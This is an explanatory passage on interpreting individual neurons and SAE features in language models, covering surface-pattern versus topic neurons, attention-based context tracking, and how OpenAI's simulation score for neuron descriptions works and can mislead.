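The best-known evidence that neurons in early layers match surface patterns comes from human judgement. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that produced the highest activation at the final word. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25, described each pattern, and labelled it "shallow" (such as a recurring phrase) or "semantic" (such as a recurring topic).

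The annotators found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 per neuron on average. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where a neuron's examples often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards. One neuron in layer 1 fired on sentences that ended in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 fired on text about television shows. A neuron in layer 6 had both kinds of pattern, because its examples ended in "base" or "bases" and were about the military.

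These labels are weak evidence. Only one person labelled each neuron, and a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 examples. The researchers also split the text into sentences, so annotators couldn't see whether a neuron had been tracking a subject from earlier sentences. Annotators labelled what they noticed in the examples, which may not be what activates the neuron.

Geva and colleagues tested what neurons respond to by editing the input text. For each of 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer, they took the 50 examples that activated it most strongly. They deleted the first token, the last token or a random one from each example, and measured the relative change in activation. Deleting the last token had the largest effect, and this effect was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if early neurons respond to the final word and later neurons to the sentence as a whole.

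However, deleting the last token also moves the measurement to the token before it. If the original ends in "the press", the edited version gives the neuron's activation on "the". A large drop therefore shows that the neuron activates more on "press" than on "the" in that context. It doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the string "press" or to one of its meanings.

One of the fully annotated neurons, in layer 5, provides better evidence on that point. Of its 25 examples, 21 end in "press". Some are about pressing buttons, others about journalists, and one about a wrestling move called a gorilla press. The neuron fires strongly on all of them, which meets the third test's criterion using naturally occurring text instead of edits. The other four examples end in "switched" (twice), "news" and "game". "News" is close to one sense of "press", and "switched" perhaps to another, so the neuron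 may respond to a region around the word's vector rather than to the exact string.

### Four sentences for one neuron

Editing the input text can help show whether a neuron responds to a surface pattern or a meaning. For example, a hypothetical "do not" neuron might fire on "not" straight after "do", "does" or "did". But it could instead respond to prohibitions, since the examples that activate it most strongly are all warnings.

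| Test sentence | Fits the rule? | Prohibition? | If the neuron fires | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please do not open the valve. | Yes | Yes | Both explanations survive | The rule is wrong or incomplete |
| The seats do not recline. | Yes | No | It doesn't need a prohibition | It needs more than the two words |
| Please never open the valve. | No | Yes | It doesn't need the two words | The meaning isn't sufficient |
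| Please do try not to open the valve. | No | Yes | The words needn't be adjacent, or the meaning is enough | Adjacency may matter |

A neuron that matches a surface pattern fires on only the first two sentences. A neuron that detects prohibitions fires on all of them except the one about the seats. If the neuron fires only on the first sentence, it needs both the words and the warning, and the rule would have high recall but poor precision in ordinary text.

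The paraphrase with "never" also tests whether the neuron responds to negation in general. The sentence about the seats can't rule that out because it is negative too. If the neuron doesn't activate on the paraphrase, neither negation nor prohibition is enough to activate it.

The researcher also has to decide where to read the activation. The paraphrase has no "not", and a prohibition neuron might fire on "never", on "open" or only at the full stop, so the sensible choice is the highest activation anywhere in the sentence.

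### Edit tests on newer models

In the closest recent work on large models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues examined SAE features that other researchers' selection methods would label as "reasoning" features. Their main models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For each model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text.

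Researchers first tested whether features responded to a surface pattern when the meaning was absent. They found the tokens and short phrases, such as "wait", that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main models, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect, meaning an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

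For the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what the feature detected and write counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature. Others paraphrased its strongest reasoning examples and were meant to bring its activation below 5% of the original maximum. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

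This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" but weaker evidence that every one of these features is a pattern matcher. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so even a feature that usually tracks reasoning could fail. Ma and colleagues also allow that some features may mix surface cues with some aspect of reasoning.

Another problem with paraphrases is that they change a lot at once. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewriting a text without changing its meaning shifted the model's internal representations strongly, sometimes more than edits that did change the meaning. These measurements cover the geometry of whole layers and don't show how single neurons behave, but they suggest that a moderate fall in activation after a paraphrase means little without a comparison edit of the same size. Ma and colleagues' requirement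 that activation fall nearly to zero partly guards against this problem.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many features have a meaning that no surface rule explains. They drew 1,000 features at random from a standard SAE trained on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In a blinded assessment, a feature passed if at least six of ten strong examples, all from different documents, shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern was enough to explain. Of the 1,000 features, 17.2% passed. The rest aren't all pattern matchers, because a feature also fails if its examples have nothing in common.

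They also removed cue words such as "wait" from the text and tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. Standard SAE features found fewer than 5% of cases, while features from SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole span of text found 66%. Both kinds of SAE used the same layer of the same model, so that layer contained information about backtracking that the standard features failed to isolate.

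These findings about SAE features may not apply to neurons. Ma and colleagues argue mathematically that training an SAE to use few features favours a stable cue like "wait" over the many different ways of expressing a change of plan. Neurons in an ordinary transformer aren't trained under that pressure. They might depend on surface cues less than SAE features do, or more, and the two studies don't show which.

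### When pattern and meaning coincide

Suppose a researcher tests the "do not" rule on instruction manuals that contain the phrase 1,000 times, 980 of them in prohibitions. The rule's precision is 1.00 for a neuron that fires on every "do not" and 0.98 for one that fires on the phrase only in prohibitions. Recall is 1.00 for both. The average precision of Foote and colleagues' graphs is 0.67 at best, so nobody would reject the rule over a difference of 0.02. The second neuron would therefore count as a pattern matcher even though its response depends on the meaning.

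Adding more text of the same kind doesn't help, because the proportion stays the same. Using only the top-activating examples can make the problem worse. If the second neuron's 20 strongest examples are all prohibitions, the precision on them rises to 1.00 and the difference disappears.

A neuron in layer 4 of the SoLU model may be matching a surface pattern. Its graph combines "category: reptiles" with the fragment "idae" at a variable distance. That fragment ends the scientific names of animal families, such as Gekkonidae for geckos. In encyclopedia entries about reptiles, the letters and the concept of a family nearly always occur together, so the graph would fit a neuron that responds to either. To find out which, someone would have to test the neuron on an entry that says "the gecko family" instead of "Gekkonidae", and on another that puts "idae" at the end of a made-up word.

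## Neurons that track a topic, a language or a kind of text

A topic neuron can stay active on words like "the" because attention carries information about the passage forward to them. Attention adds up small pieces of evidence from many earlier tokens, and the neuron responds to the total.

### How attention adds up the evidence

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out this mechanism for the first layer of GPT-2 small. An attention block consists of several heads, twelve per layer in this model, each with its own weights for mixing information from the tokens so far. Gibson shows that the weight on the token at position i is approximately

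weight(i) = pos(i) × content(i) / D

Here pos(i) is the weight position i would get if all the tokens were identical, and content(i) measures how strongly the head favours the token at that position. D is the sum of pos × content over all positions, so the weights add up to 1. This approximation typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

D depends on every token in the text, so the same word could count for more in one text than in another. But if a head spreads its attention widely and does not weight particular tokens much more heavily than others, D is an average over many tokens and varies little between texts. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the variance of D is proportional to the sum of the squared pos(i). That sum is 0.01 for a head that attends evenly to 100 tokens and 0.2 for one that attends evenly to five, so the variance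 is twenty times larger for the second head.

Six heads in the first layer (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) attend widely, with weights that fall off slowly with distance. Gibson measured D for each of them on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant from then on. The rest of the calculation uses only the model's weights. For one neuron and one token in the vocabulary, it goes roughly as follows:

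1. Work out what each of the six heads would copy from that token.
2. Take the dot product of each result with the neuron's input vector, which shows how far it pushes the neuron up or down.
3. Multiply by the head's preference for the token and divide by D.
4. Add up the six results.

The result is the token's contribution to that neuron. The sum of these contributions, each multiplied by pos(i), is an estimate of the evidence from a whole passage.

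Suppose a neuron for British English gets a contribution of 6 from each British spelling, such as "colour", and −6 from each American one, such as "color". In a passage of 100 equally weighted tokens, ten British spellings and 90 neutral words give a total of 0.6. Replacing one "colour" with "color" lowers the total only to 0.48. A single token can't cancel the evidence from the others, so the neuron can stay active through a long run of neutral words.

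### What the first-layer neurons respond to

Gibson kept a neuron if the 20th-largest contribution to it, ignoring the sign, was above 5.0. This rule excludes neurons that only a few tokens affect strongly. Gibson found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons this way in a layer of 3,072. According to Gibson, most of these correspond to particular topics, while the lists for some others consist of "glitch tokens", odd fragments with no apparent theme.

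The published list of neurons can't be used to calculate a more exact share because it leaves some neurons out. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled the neurons from their top 50 tokens, with instructions to omit any neuron that had many glitch tokens or seemed offensive. Gibson also left out several neurons that appeared to encode social stereotypes.

Many of the remaining lists are convincing. Neuron 508 gets its largest contributions from words such as "Jupiter", "telescope" and "galaxies". Neuron 704 separates British and other Commonwealth English from American English. "Favour", "BBC" and "Melbourne" contribute positively, while "color", "Texas" and "baseball" contribute negatively. This neuron wasn't active on the calibration text, so Gibson found it from the weights alone.

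Neuron 65 is labelled "sports fandom". Its top tokens include "coach", "quarterback" and "ESPN", but also "gonna", "Thanks", "Reddit" and several swear words. It seems to track both a subject and a style of writing, so a formal match report might activate it less than an argument between fans. Other labels are doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 labelled neuron 1382 "medical symptoms and conditions", but its top tokens include "famous", "surprising" and "Genius" as well as "headache" and "malaria".

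Tracking a topic this way requires little understanding of meaning. Heads in the first layer work on token vectors that no earlier attention has changed, so "press" makes the same contribution whether the text is about newspapers or wrestling. Neuron 704 could recognize British English with little more than a weighted count of spellings and place names. No short rule over nearby tokens predicts its activity, so it isn't a pattern matcher as defined earlier, but a long list of words might predict it. Topic neurons in later layers can use richer evidence, because the vectors that attention collects there already include some context.

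Gibson checked the estimates by running the model on 1,000 random web texts, replacing the current token at each position with "the" so that only the surrounding text could affect the result. The median correlation between the estimated and true evidence was 0.95 across the selected neurons. The estimates were less accurate for texts with an unusual proportion of very common words, such as the Bible. There, they were consistently too low for a neuron that responds to religion.

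This is good evidence about what the six heads deliver to a neuron, but weaker evidence about when the neuron fires, which also depends on the current token and the other six heads. The analysis also relies on GPT-2's way of encoding position. In models that encode position by rotating vectors, such as the Llama family, a head's preference between two words can depend on where the words are, and Gibson didn't extend the method to these models.

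### Finding topic neurons with labelled text

An older method starts with a topic and searches for a neuron that tracks it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, but these were limited to k neurons. Setting k = 1 means searching for the single neuron that best predicts the label. Gurnee was also lead author of the later study on universal neurons, which also found neurons that track topics.

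The study covered seven models in the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For topic neurons, Gurnee and colleagues labeled European Parliament proceedings by language, source files by programming language, and texts by the collection they came from, such as patents. They averaged each neuron's activations over a text before training the probe. An average can't distinguish a neuron that fires on all French words from one that fires only on French nouns, so they also recorded the best neurons' activations token by token.

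Some neurons were active almost only in French, in code written in the language Go, or in US patents. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers. In a 1-billion-parameter model, for example, neuron 3108 in layer 6 fires on the keyword "return" in Go but not in the many other programming languages that use it. One role of these neurons may therefore be to distinguish between uses of the same token.

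Gibson's first-layer neurons don't contradict this. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so its first-layer neurons receive only the current token and can't track a topic. The two searches also differ in that a probe picks the best neuron for a chosen label, while Gibson's method picks any neuron that the wider text strongly affects.

Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the average loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so larger models may spread the same information over more neurons. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the trend suggests that a much larger model may not have a single, important "French neuron".

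Gurnee and colleagues used the same probes to look for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either word in other pairs. They found many, but each also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that phrases can share neurons with little confusion because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Topics can overlap for hundreds of tokens, as in a French legal text, so a neuron that stood for both French and legal text would cause constant confusion. This would explain why topic neurons seem less polysemantic, although Gurnee and colleagues stress that this is hard to prove. Their French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code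 neurons stop firing inside comments.

A probe's score can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they hardly affected the score.

### A German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied how later layers use a topic neuron. They chose a neuron that is active on German text, neuron 669 in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model. A probe that uses only a cut-off on this neuron's activation can tell German tokens from English ones with an F1 score of 0.97.

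To test the neuron's importance, Quirke and colleagues fixed its activation at its average value on English text, so later layers received its usual English signal whatever the language. In the fully trained model, this raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

The neuron can affect a prediction directly, through its own output vector, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. To isolate the direct effect, the researchers fixed the neuron's activation but gave all later components their activations from a normal run. To isolate the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later components their activations from a run in which it was fixed. Both effects were large. The neuron directly makes common German tokens more likely and has almost no effect on common English ones.

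Much of the indirect effect comes from what Quirke and colleagues call contextual n-grams. Neurons in later layers respond to the beginning of a common German phrase and make its next token more likely, but only if the German neuron is active. The researchers collected 189 such phrases, each three tokens long, and placed each one after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most common in German. The model therefore had a German context but no meaningful sentence to help it predict the phrase. In the fully trained model, fixing the German neuron's activation more than doubled the loss on these phrases, and nearly all of the increase was indirect.

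They selected phrases for which the neuron mattered a lot, so the result doesn't show how many German phrases depend on it. They also note that the phrase detectors don't correspond to individual neurons, so a combination of neurons probably detects each phrase. The experiment therefore shows that phrase detection can depend on a topic neuron, but it doesn't identify an individual phrase neuron that does.

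A coverage count would miss this kind of dependence, and a description naming only the phrase would be wrong whenever the same tokens appeared in another language.

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when each part formed:

| Saved copy | German neuron | German phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Around 10 | Begins to separate German from English | The model learns to predict nearly all of them |
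| 13 | F1 score reaches 0.90 | Predictions don't depend on the neuron |
| 20 | Fixing it raises the loss on German text by 0.4% | Fixing the neuron still has a negligible effect |
| 30 | F1 score reaches 0.97 | Dependence on the neuron begins to grow |
| 100 | Fixing it raises the loss on German text by over 10% | Predictions depend heavily on the neuron |

The neuron and the phrases formed separately, during a burst in which the model also acquired most of its general ability in both languages. Quirke and colleagues think the burst might partly reflect the training schedule, which gradually increases the size of the updates at the start. After the burst, the connection between the neuron and the phrases grew slowly over the rest of training.

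It isn't clear why they became connected, because the model's predictions of these phrases barely improved after the initial burst. The paper suggests the connection reduces interference. For example, "die" is a common German article and an English verb, so a neuron that continues German phrases containing "die" could add noise when the model processes English text, unless something switched it off. This explanation fits the finding that phrases share neurons, but the researchers didn't test it.

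The study also found 229 neurons that could distinguish German from English with an F1 score above 0.85 at some point in training. Most lost this ability soon after the burst, and holding most of the 229 at a fixed value had no noticeable effect on the loss. A neuron can therefore track a language accurately even if the model makes little use of that neuron.

### Neurons that fire on most tokens

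Some neurons fire on nearly everything, so neither a list of tokens nor a topic describes them well. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined seven such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They fire on between 79.2% and 91.4% of tokens. Balogh calls them consensus neurons because their joint activity marks text that the model finds ordinary. For four of them, the paper gives examples of text where they fall silent or fire much less:

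| Neuron | Share of tokens | Fires on | Silent or fires much less on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.4% | "and", "but" and "also" in mid-clause | Clause boundaries |
| 2361 | 84.1% | "that", "while", "neither" | "There", "United" |
| 2460 | 86.0% | "an", "into", "per" | "According" (3.3%) |
| 2600 | 79.2% | Dollar signs, dates, names | "natural" (1.8%), "social" (3.1%) |

Neuron 2460 fires on about 440,000 of the 512,000 tokens. Any description of what those tokens share would have to cover most of written English, and knowing that they include "an" and "into" barely narrows it down. The neuron barely fires on "According", which is much more distinctive. For neurons like this, describing the exceptions is likely to be more useful than describing the firing, but the standard pipeline only has the explainer describe the firing.

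The high firing rates depend on a low cut-off. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs. *Darkness Visible* counts any activation further than 0.1 from zero, so some of these dips count as firing. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), from the previous month, counted only activations above +0.1, which gave neuron 2 a rate of 78.3% instead of 88.4%. The seven neurons averaged 74.5% with that cut-off and 23.4% with a cut-off of 1.0. So these neurons are weakly active on most tokens and strongly active on a minority.

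Their labels aren't stable either. The earlier paper gave neuron 2460 the role "content words", which is hard to reconcile with the tokens "an", "into" and "per". Balogh acknowledged in that paper that the labels came from looking at the top tokens and had not been independently validated.

The last MLP matters more to the model's predictions when the seven neurons are silent. When Balogh removed the whole MLP's output, perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are) rose by 43.3% at tokens where none of the seven fired and by 10.1% where all of them did. This correlation doesn't show that the seven neurons control anything. Balogh found no clear version of the pattern in the two larger GPT-2 models, but tested neurons with the same index numbers, which have no special relationship to those in the small model.

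### Variation between and within passages

One way to separate token neurons from topic neurons is to compare how much their activations vary between passages and within them. The total variance over a set of passages is the variance of the passage averages plus the average variance within a passage. The table applies this split to two invented four-token excerpts from the middle of longer texts, one about a court case and one about cooking.

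| Neuron | "the court held that" | "she held the pan" | Share of variance between passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on "held" | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0% |
| Fires on "held" in legal text only | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 14% |
| Tracks law | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 96% |

The token neuron has the same average activation in both passages and varies only within them. The topic neuron varies little within each passage, but its activation differs greatly between the two. The neuron that requires both the word and the subject, as the German phrase detectors do, is much closer to a token neuron on this measure, even though it never fires outside legal text.

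A researcher who looks only at the legal passage can't tell the first two neurons apart, because both show a clear peak there. The topic neuron has no such peak.

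## Scoring a description by simulating the neuron

One way to check a description is to predict the neuron's activations from it. A scorer called a simulator reads the description and some text, then predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. Both models are old, but researchers still use the same score, often with the same mixture of test text.

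### From excerpts to a description

The pipeline first runs GPT-2 XL on 64-token excerpts and records every neuron's activation at every token. Accounts of the corpus size range from 50,000 to 60,000 excerpts (3.2 to 3.8 million tokens). For each neuron, the pipeline then ranks the excerpts by their highest activation. According to Atkinson and Feucht's lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), GPT-4 wrote each description from the top 20 excerpts. Other accounts say it saw only five.

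Ranking texts by their highest activation favours those with sharp peaks. Suppose a law neuron stays at 4 throughout a court report, but in a recipe it reaches 9 on one odd word and is near zero elsewhere. The recipe ranks higher, although the court report is a better example of what the neuron usually does.

A Chinese-language post, CSDN's *大语言模型的解释*, reproduces much of the paper's account of the prompts. The prompt first gives GPT-4 a few worked examples about other neurons, with descriptions written by researchers. In one example, which includes the phrase "the sense of togetherness in our town", the token "together" has an activation of 3, "ness" has 7, "town" has 1 and the rest have 0. The description is "phrases related to community". The prompt then gives the excerpts for the new neuron in the same format, with one token and its activation per line, and GPT-4 completes a sentence that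 begins "the main thing this neuron does is find".

The prompt shows activations as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Ten is the highest activation recorded for that neuron, and negative activations become 0. If fewer than 20% of the tokens in an excerpt have a non-zero value, the prompt repeats those tokens without the rest, which helped GPT-4 focus on them.

This format suits token neurons better than topic neurons. For example, a neuron might reach 20 on one rare word but stay at 0.9 through every French passage. On the new scale, 0.9 becomes 0.45 and rounds to 0, so GPT-4 would see the response to the rare word but not the response to French. The second list also removes the context around the active tokens. The fixed opening is worded for one main thing, which makes it hard to describe a polysemantic neuron.

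### From a description to predicted activations

The simulator gets the description and a new excerpt, but no activations. At each token it has to choose a whole number from 0 to 10. The pipeline doesn't simply take the number that GPT-4 considers most likely. It reads the probability that GPT-4 assigns to each of the eleven numbers and calculates the average they imply:

predicted activation = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)

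If GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.2 to 0, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the prediction is the expected value, 3.5 + 2.4 = 5.9. Using the expected value rewards a simulator for expressing uncertainty, but it also makes the predictions more uniform. Given only the information that a neuron responds to legal text, a simulator might assign a probability of 0.5 each to 0 and 10 for every word in a court report, and so predict 5 for all of them.

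Simulating one token at a time was slow because each token needed a separate run of GPT-4. Bills and colleagues therefore put the word "unknown" beside every token in the excerpt. The worked examples in the prompt switch from "unknown" to real numbers at a random point, so GPT-4 assigns some probability to a number at every position. A single run then gives these probabilities for the whole excerpt.

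The last step is to compare the two lists of numbers. Write a for the true activation at a token and â for the predicted one. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula from OpenAI's released code, which is the standard Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (a − mean a)(â − mean â) / √[ Σ (a − mean a)² × Σ (â − mean â)² ]

The sums run over all tokens in all the test excerpts together. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activation, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction or adding 3 to each leaves the score unchanged, so the predictions don't have to match the neuron's true scale.

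Bills and colleagues also tried ablation scoring, in which they put the predicted activations back into the model, but they relied mainly on correlation because it takes much less compute.

### Random text and top-activating text

The score depends heavily on which excerpts are in the test. Random excerpts test whether a description predicts what the neuron does on any text, as a full description should, but most neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have about a 3% chance of containing a firing. In the other 97% of cases, the score measures how well the simulator predicts small fluctuations around the resting value.

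Polysemantic neurons cause a second problem. Random text samples all of a neuron's triggers, but a short description may cover only one. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the researchers still wanted to know how well the method would work if somebody solved polysemanticity, so the researchers reported a second score, called top-and-random. It adds excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly to the random ones, usually five of each.

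A high top-and-random score is the weaker result. It shows that a description predicts the neuron's strongest responses and can distinguish them from a small sample of ordinary text. It is little evidence that the description predicts moderate activations, which make up few of the test tokens. OpenAI interpreted a score of at least 0.8 only in terms of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". It also warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unusual text, because it describes a correlation without explaining what causes the neuron to fire.

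### What GPT-4 achieved on GPT-2 XL

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said most of those neurons were not very interesting. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data.

Human descriptions didn't score much better, averaging 0.18 according to National Taiwan University's lecture slides *用 AI 來解釋 AI*. So the low scores aren't mainly due to GPT-4 writing poor descriptions. The neurons may have no short description, or the simulator may be unable to predict activations accurately from a good description. The second possibility is serious because Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improved with size but were still worse than people.

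The slides also show cases where GPT-4 failed. It described one neuron as finding "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", and this description scored 0.14. A person who examined the neuron concluded that it fires after a spelling mistake. GPT-4 described another as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessives, but the human explanation was that it fires when a pattern in the text breaks. In both cases, the active tokens have little in common except their relationship to the preceding text, which is hard to see in a list of tokens with numbers beside them.

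Scores were lower for later layers than for early ones. They were also much lower for larger subject models, and OpenAI suggested that the two trends might be related, since larger models have more late layers. The drop across layers agrees with the earlier finding by Foote and colleagues that lists of tokens predict later neurons less well. GPT-4 may have been worse at finding or simulating what late neurons respond to, so the low scores don't show that these neurons are meaningless.

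Larger explainers produced better descriptions, though the improvement was slow. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, then revise the description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. In an example from the Taiwanese slides, the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly each contain "all", but the neuron doesn't activate on other sentences with that word. Including those sentences shows that "not all" is a better description than "all".

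Bills and colleagues also applied the method to directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, and simulated its activations from the description. They then held the predictions fixed, adjusted the direction to correlate better with them, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain comes from the procedure itself, which fits the direction to the description. But the result shows that short descriptions can fit directions that aren't neurons, which is also the idea behind SAE features.

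OpenAI later found a small error in these data. Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, a copy of the notes published with the code, explains that the researchers had used a slightly different version of the GELU function from GPT-2's. The median error in an activation was 0.009 in GPT-2 small, where they measured the effect. This is unlikely to have changed the overall results, although it could matter for neurons with very weak activations.

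### A table of tokens as the rival

To judge GPT-4's descriptions, a researcher needs to know how well a method with no description would do. Bills and colleagues compared three predictors across the layers of GPT-2 XL. The first used GPT-4's description of the top-activating excerpts. The second looked up each token's average activation in a table, whereas the similar baseline used by Foote and colleagues stored each token's highest activation. The third used a description that GPT-4 wrote after seeing only the tokens with the highest averages, to test whether an English summary of the table works as well as the table itself.

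For a token neuron such as the one that fires on "held", the table is almost perfect, and GPT-4 can at best match it.

For a topic neuron, the table fails on words like "the", but its predictions are still partly right because some words are tied to the topic. "Tenant" occurs mostly in legal text, so a law neuron's average activation on it is high, and the table predicts activity there without any information about the passage. A simulator that reads the excerpt could do better, because it can use the context to identify "the" as part of a court report.

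The comparison also helps find neurons that depend on context. If a description predicts a neuron much better than the table does, something other than the current token must affect the neuron. According to the paper's credits, one researcher found many non-trivial neurons this way, including some that respond to similes. "Like" has the same entry in the table whether the text is "she sang like a bird" or "I like tea", but a description that mentions comparisons can separate the two. The published data include a list of such neurons, sorted into clusters, but these were listed because they are interesting, so the list doesn't show how common they are.

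The search also misses context-dependent neurons that GPT-4 described poorly. For example, comparing scores wouldn't have revealed the neuron that fires when a pattern breaks, because its description was poor, and a different researcher found it.

### Splitting the score into two parts

The previous section separated a neuron's variance into a part between passages and a part within them. Chen shows that the simulation score splits in the same way:

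r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

- η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between sequences, meaning between the average activation of one test excerpt and that of another. The letter η is the Greek eta.
- η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations.
- r_w is the correlation within sequences. To calculate it, subtract from each true activation the average of its sequence, do the same with the predictions, and correlate what is left over all tokens.
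- r_b is the correlation between sequences. It compares the true average of each sequence with the predicted average, and gives longer sequences more weight.

The formula follows from splitting the numerator of the Pearson correlation. Each activation is its sequence's average plus a remainder. The products of averages with remainders add up to zero, which leaves one sum for the averages and one for the remainders. The square roots convert each sum into a correlation weighted by how much of the variance lies in the averages or in the remainders.

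The first term measures whether the simulator picks the right tokens inside an excerpt, and the second measures whether it picks the right excerpts. A description such as "legal text" mainly helps with the second.

If a simulator predicts one constant value for each excerpt, η̂ is 1 and the first term disappears. The score becomes r_b × η, which can't exceed η. The neuron's own variation between excerpts therefore limits the score, however accurate the description is about the topic.

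### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. The test has two sequences of four tokens: "the court held tenants", from a longer sentence about who was liable, and "she peeled the pears". In the first sequence, the token neuron has activations of 0, 0, 10, 0 and the topic neuron has 2, 6, 4, 8. Neither neuron responds to the second sequence, and the simulator predicts zero for all of its tokens. The table shows four possible predictions for the first sequence.

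| Neuron | Prediction for "the court held tenants" | Within | Between | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (0, 0, 10, 0) | 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Token (0, 0, 10, 0) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Topic (2, 6, 4, 8) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Topic (2, 6, 4, 8) | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

For the token neuron, the sequence averages are 2.5 and 0, and the overall average is 1.25. The squared differences from the overall average add up to 87.5. When each activation is replaced with its sequence's average, they add up to 12.5, so η² is 12.5/87.5, or 0.14, and η is 0.38. This is the score for the broad description "legal text" in the second row. The score falls from 1.00 to 0.38 because most of this neuron's variance is within the first sequence, where a constant prediction can't explain any of it.

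The topic neuron has sequence averages of 5 and 0. Its squared differences add up to 70, of which 50 comes from the difference between the sequence averages. So η² is 0.71 and the constant prediction scores 0.85. This is a good score, but below the 1.00 that the token neuron gets from an equally correct description. The description "legal text" doesn't contain the information needed to reach 1.00, such as the neuron's activation of 8 on "tenants" and only 4 on "held". If the neuron had stayed at 5 on all four words, the constant prediction would have scored 1.00.

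The last row uses the same neuron and description, but this time the simulator assigns all the activation to "court", the only word it treats as clearly legal. The score falls to 0.45. Since the two sequences have different averages, and two points always lie on a line, r_b is still 1. But η̂ drops from 1 to 0.38, because most of the variation in the predictions is now within the first sequence. The within-sequence correlation, 0.26, isn't high enough to offset this drop.

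The score also depends on which token the simulator chooses. A prediction of 10 on "tenants" alone scores 0.70, on "held" alone 0.19, and on "the" alone −0.06, although the description is correct in all of these cases. For a topic neuron, the score therefore partly measures whether the simulator spreads its predictions over the passage or concentrates them on a few words. A simulator whose prompt contains mostly examples of token neurons could easily learn to concentrate them.

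### Why the test needs text on other subjects

Suppose the researcher drops the sentence about pears and keeps only the legal sequence. The predictions are now 5, 5, 5, 5, so each one equals their average. This makes both the numerator and the denominator of the Pearson formula zero, so the score is undefined.

In practice, a simulator's predictions are never perfectly constant, which makes the problem worse. Correlation ignores scale, so a difference of 0.1 between predictions counts as much as a difference of 10. For the topic neuron, predictions of 5.0, 5.1, 5.0, 5.1 give a correlation of 0.89, while predictions of 5.1, 5.0, 5.1, 5.0 give −0.89.

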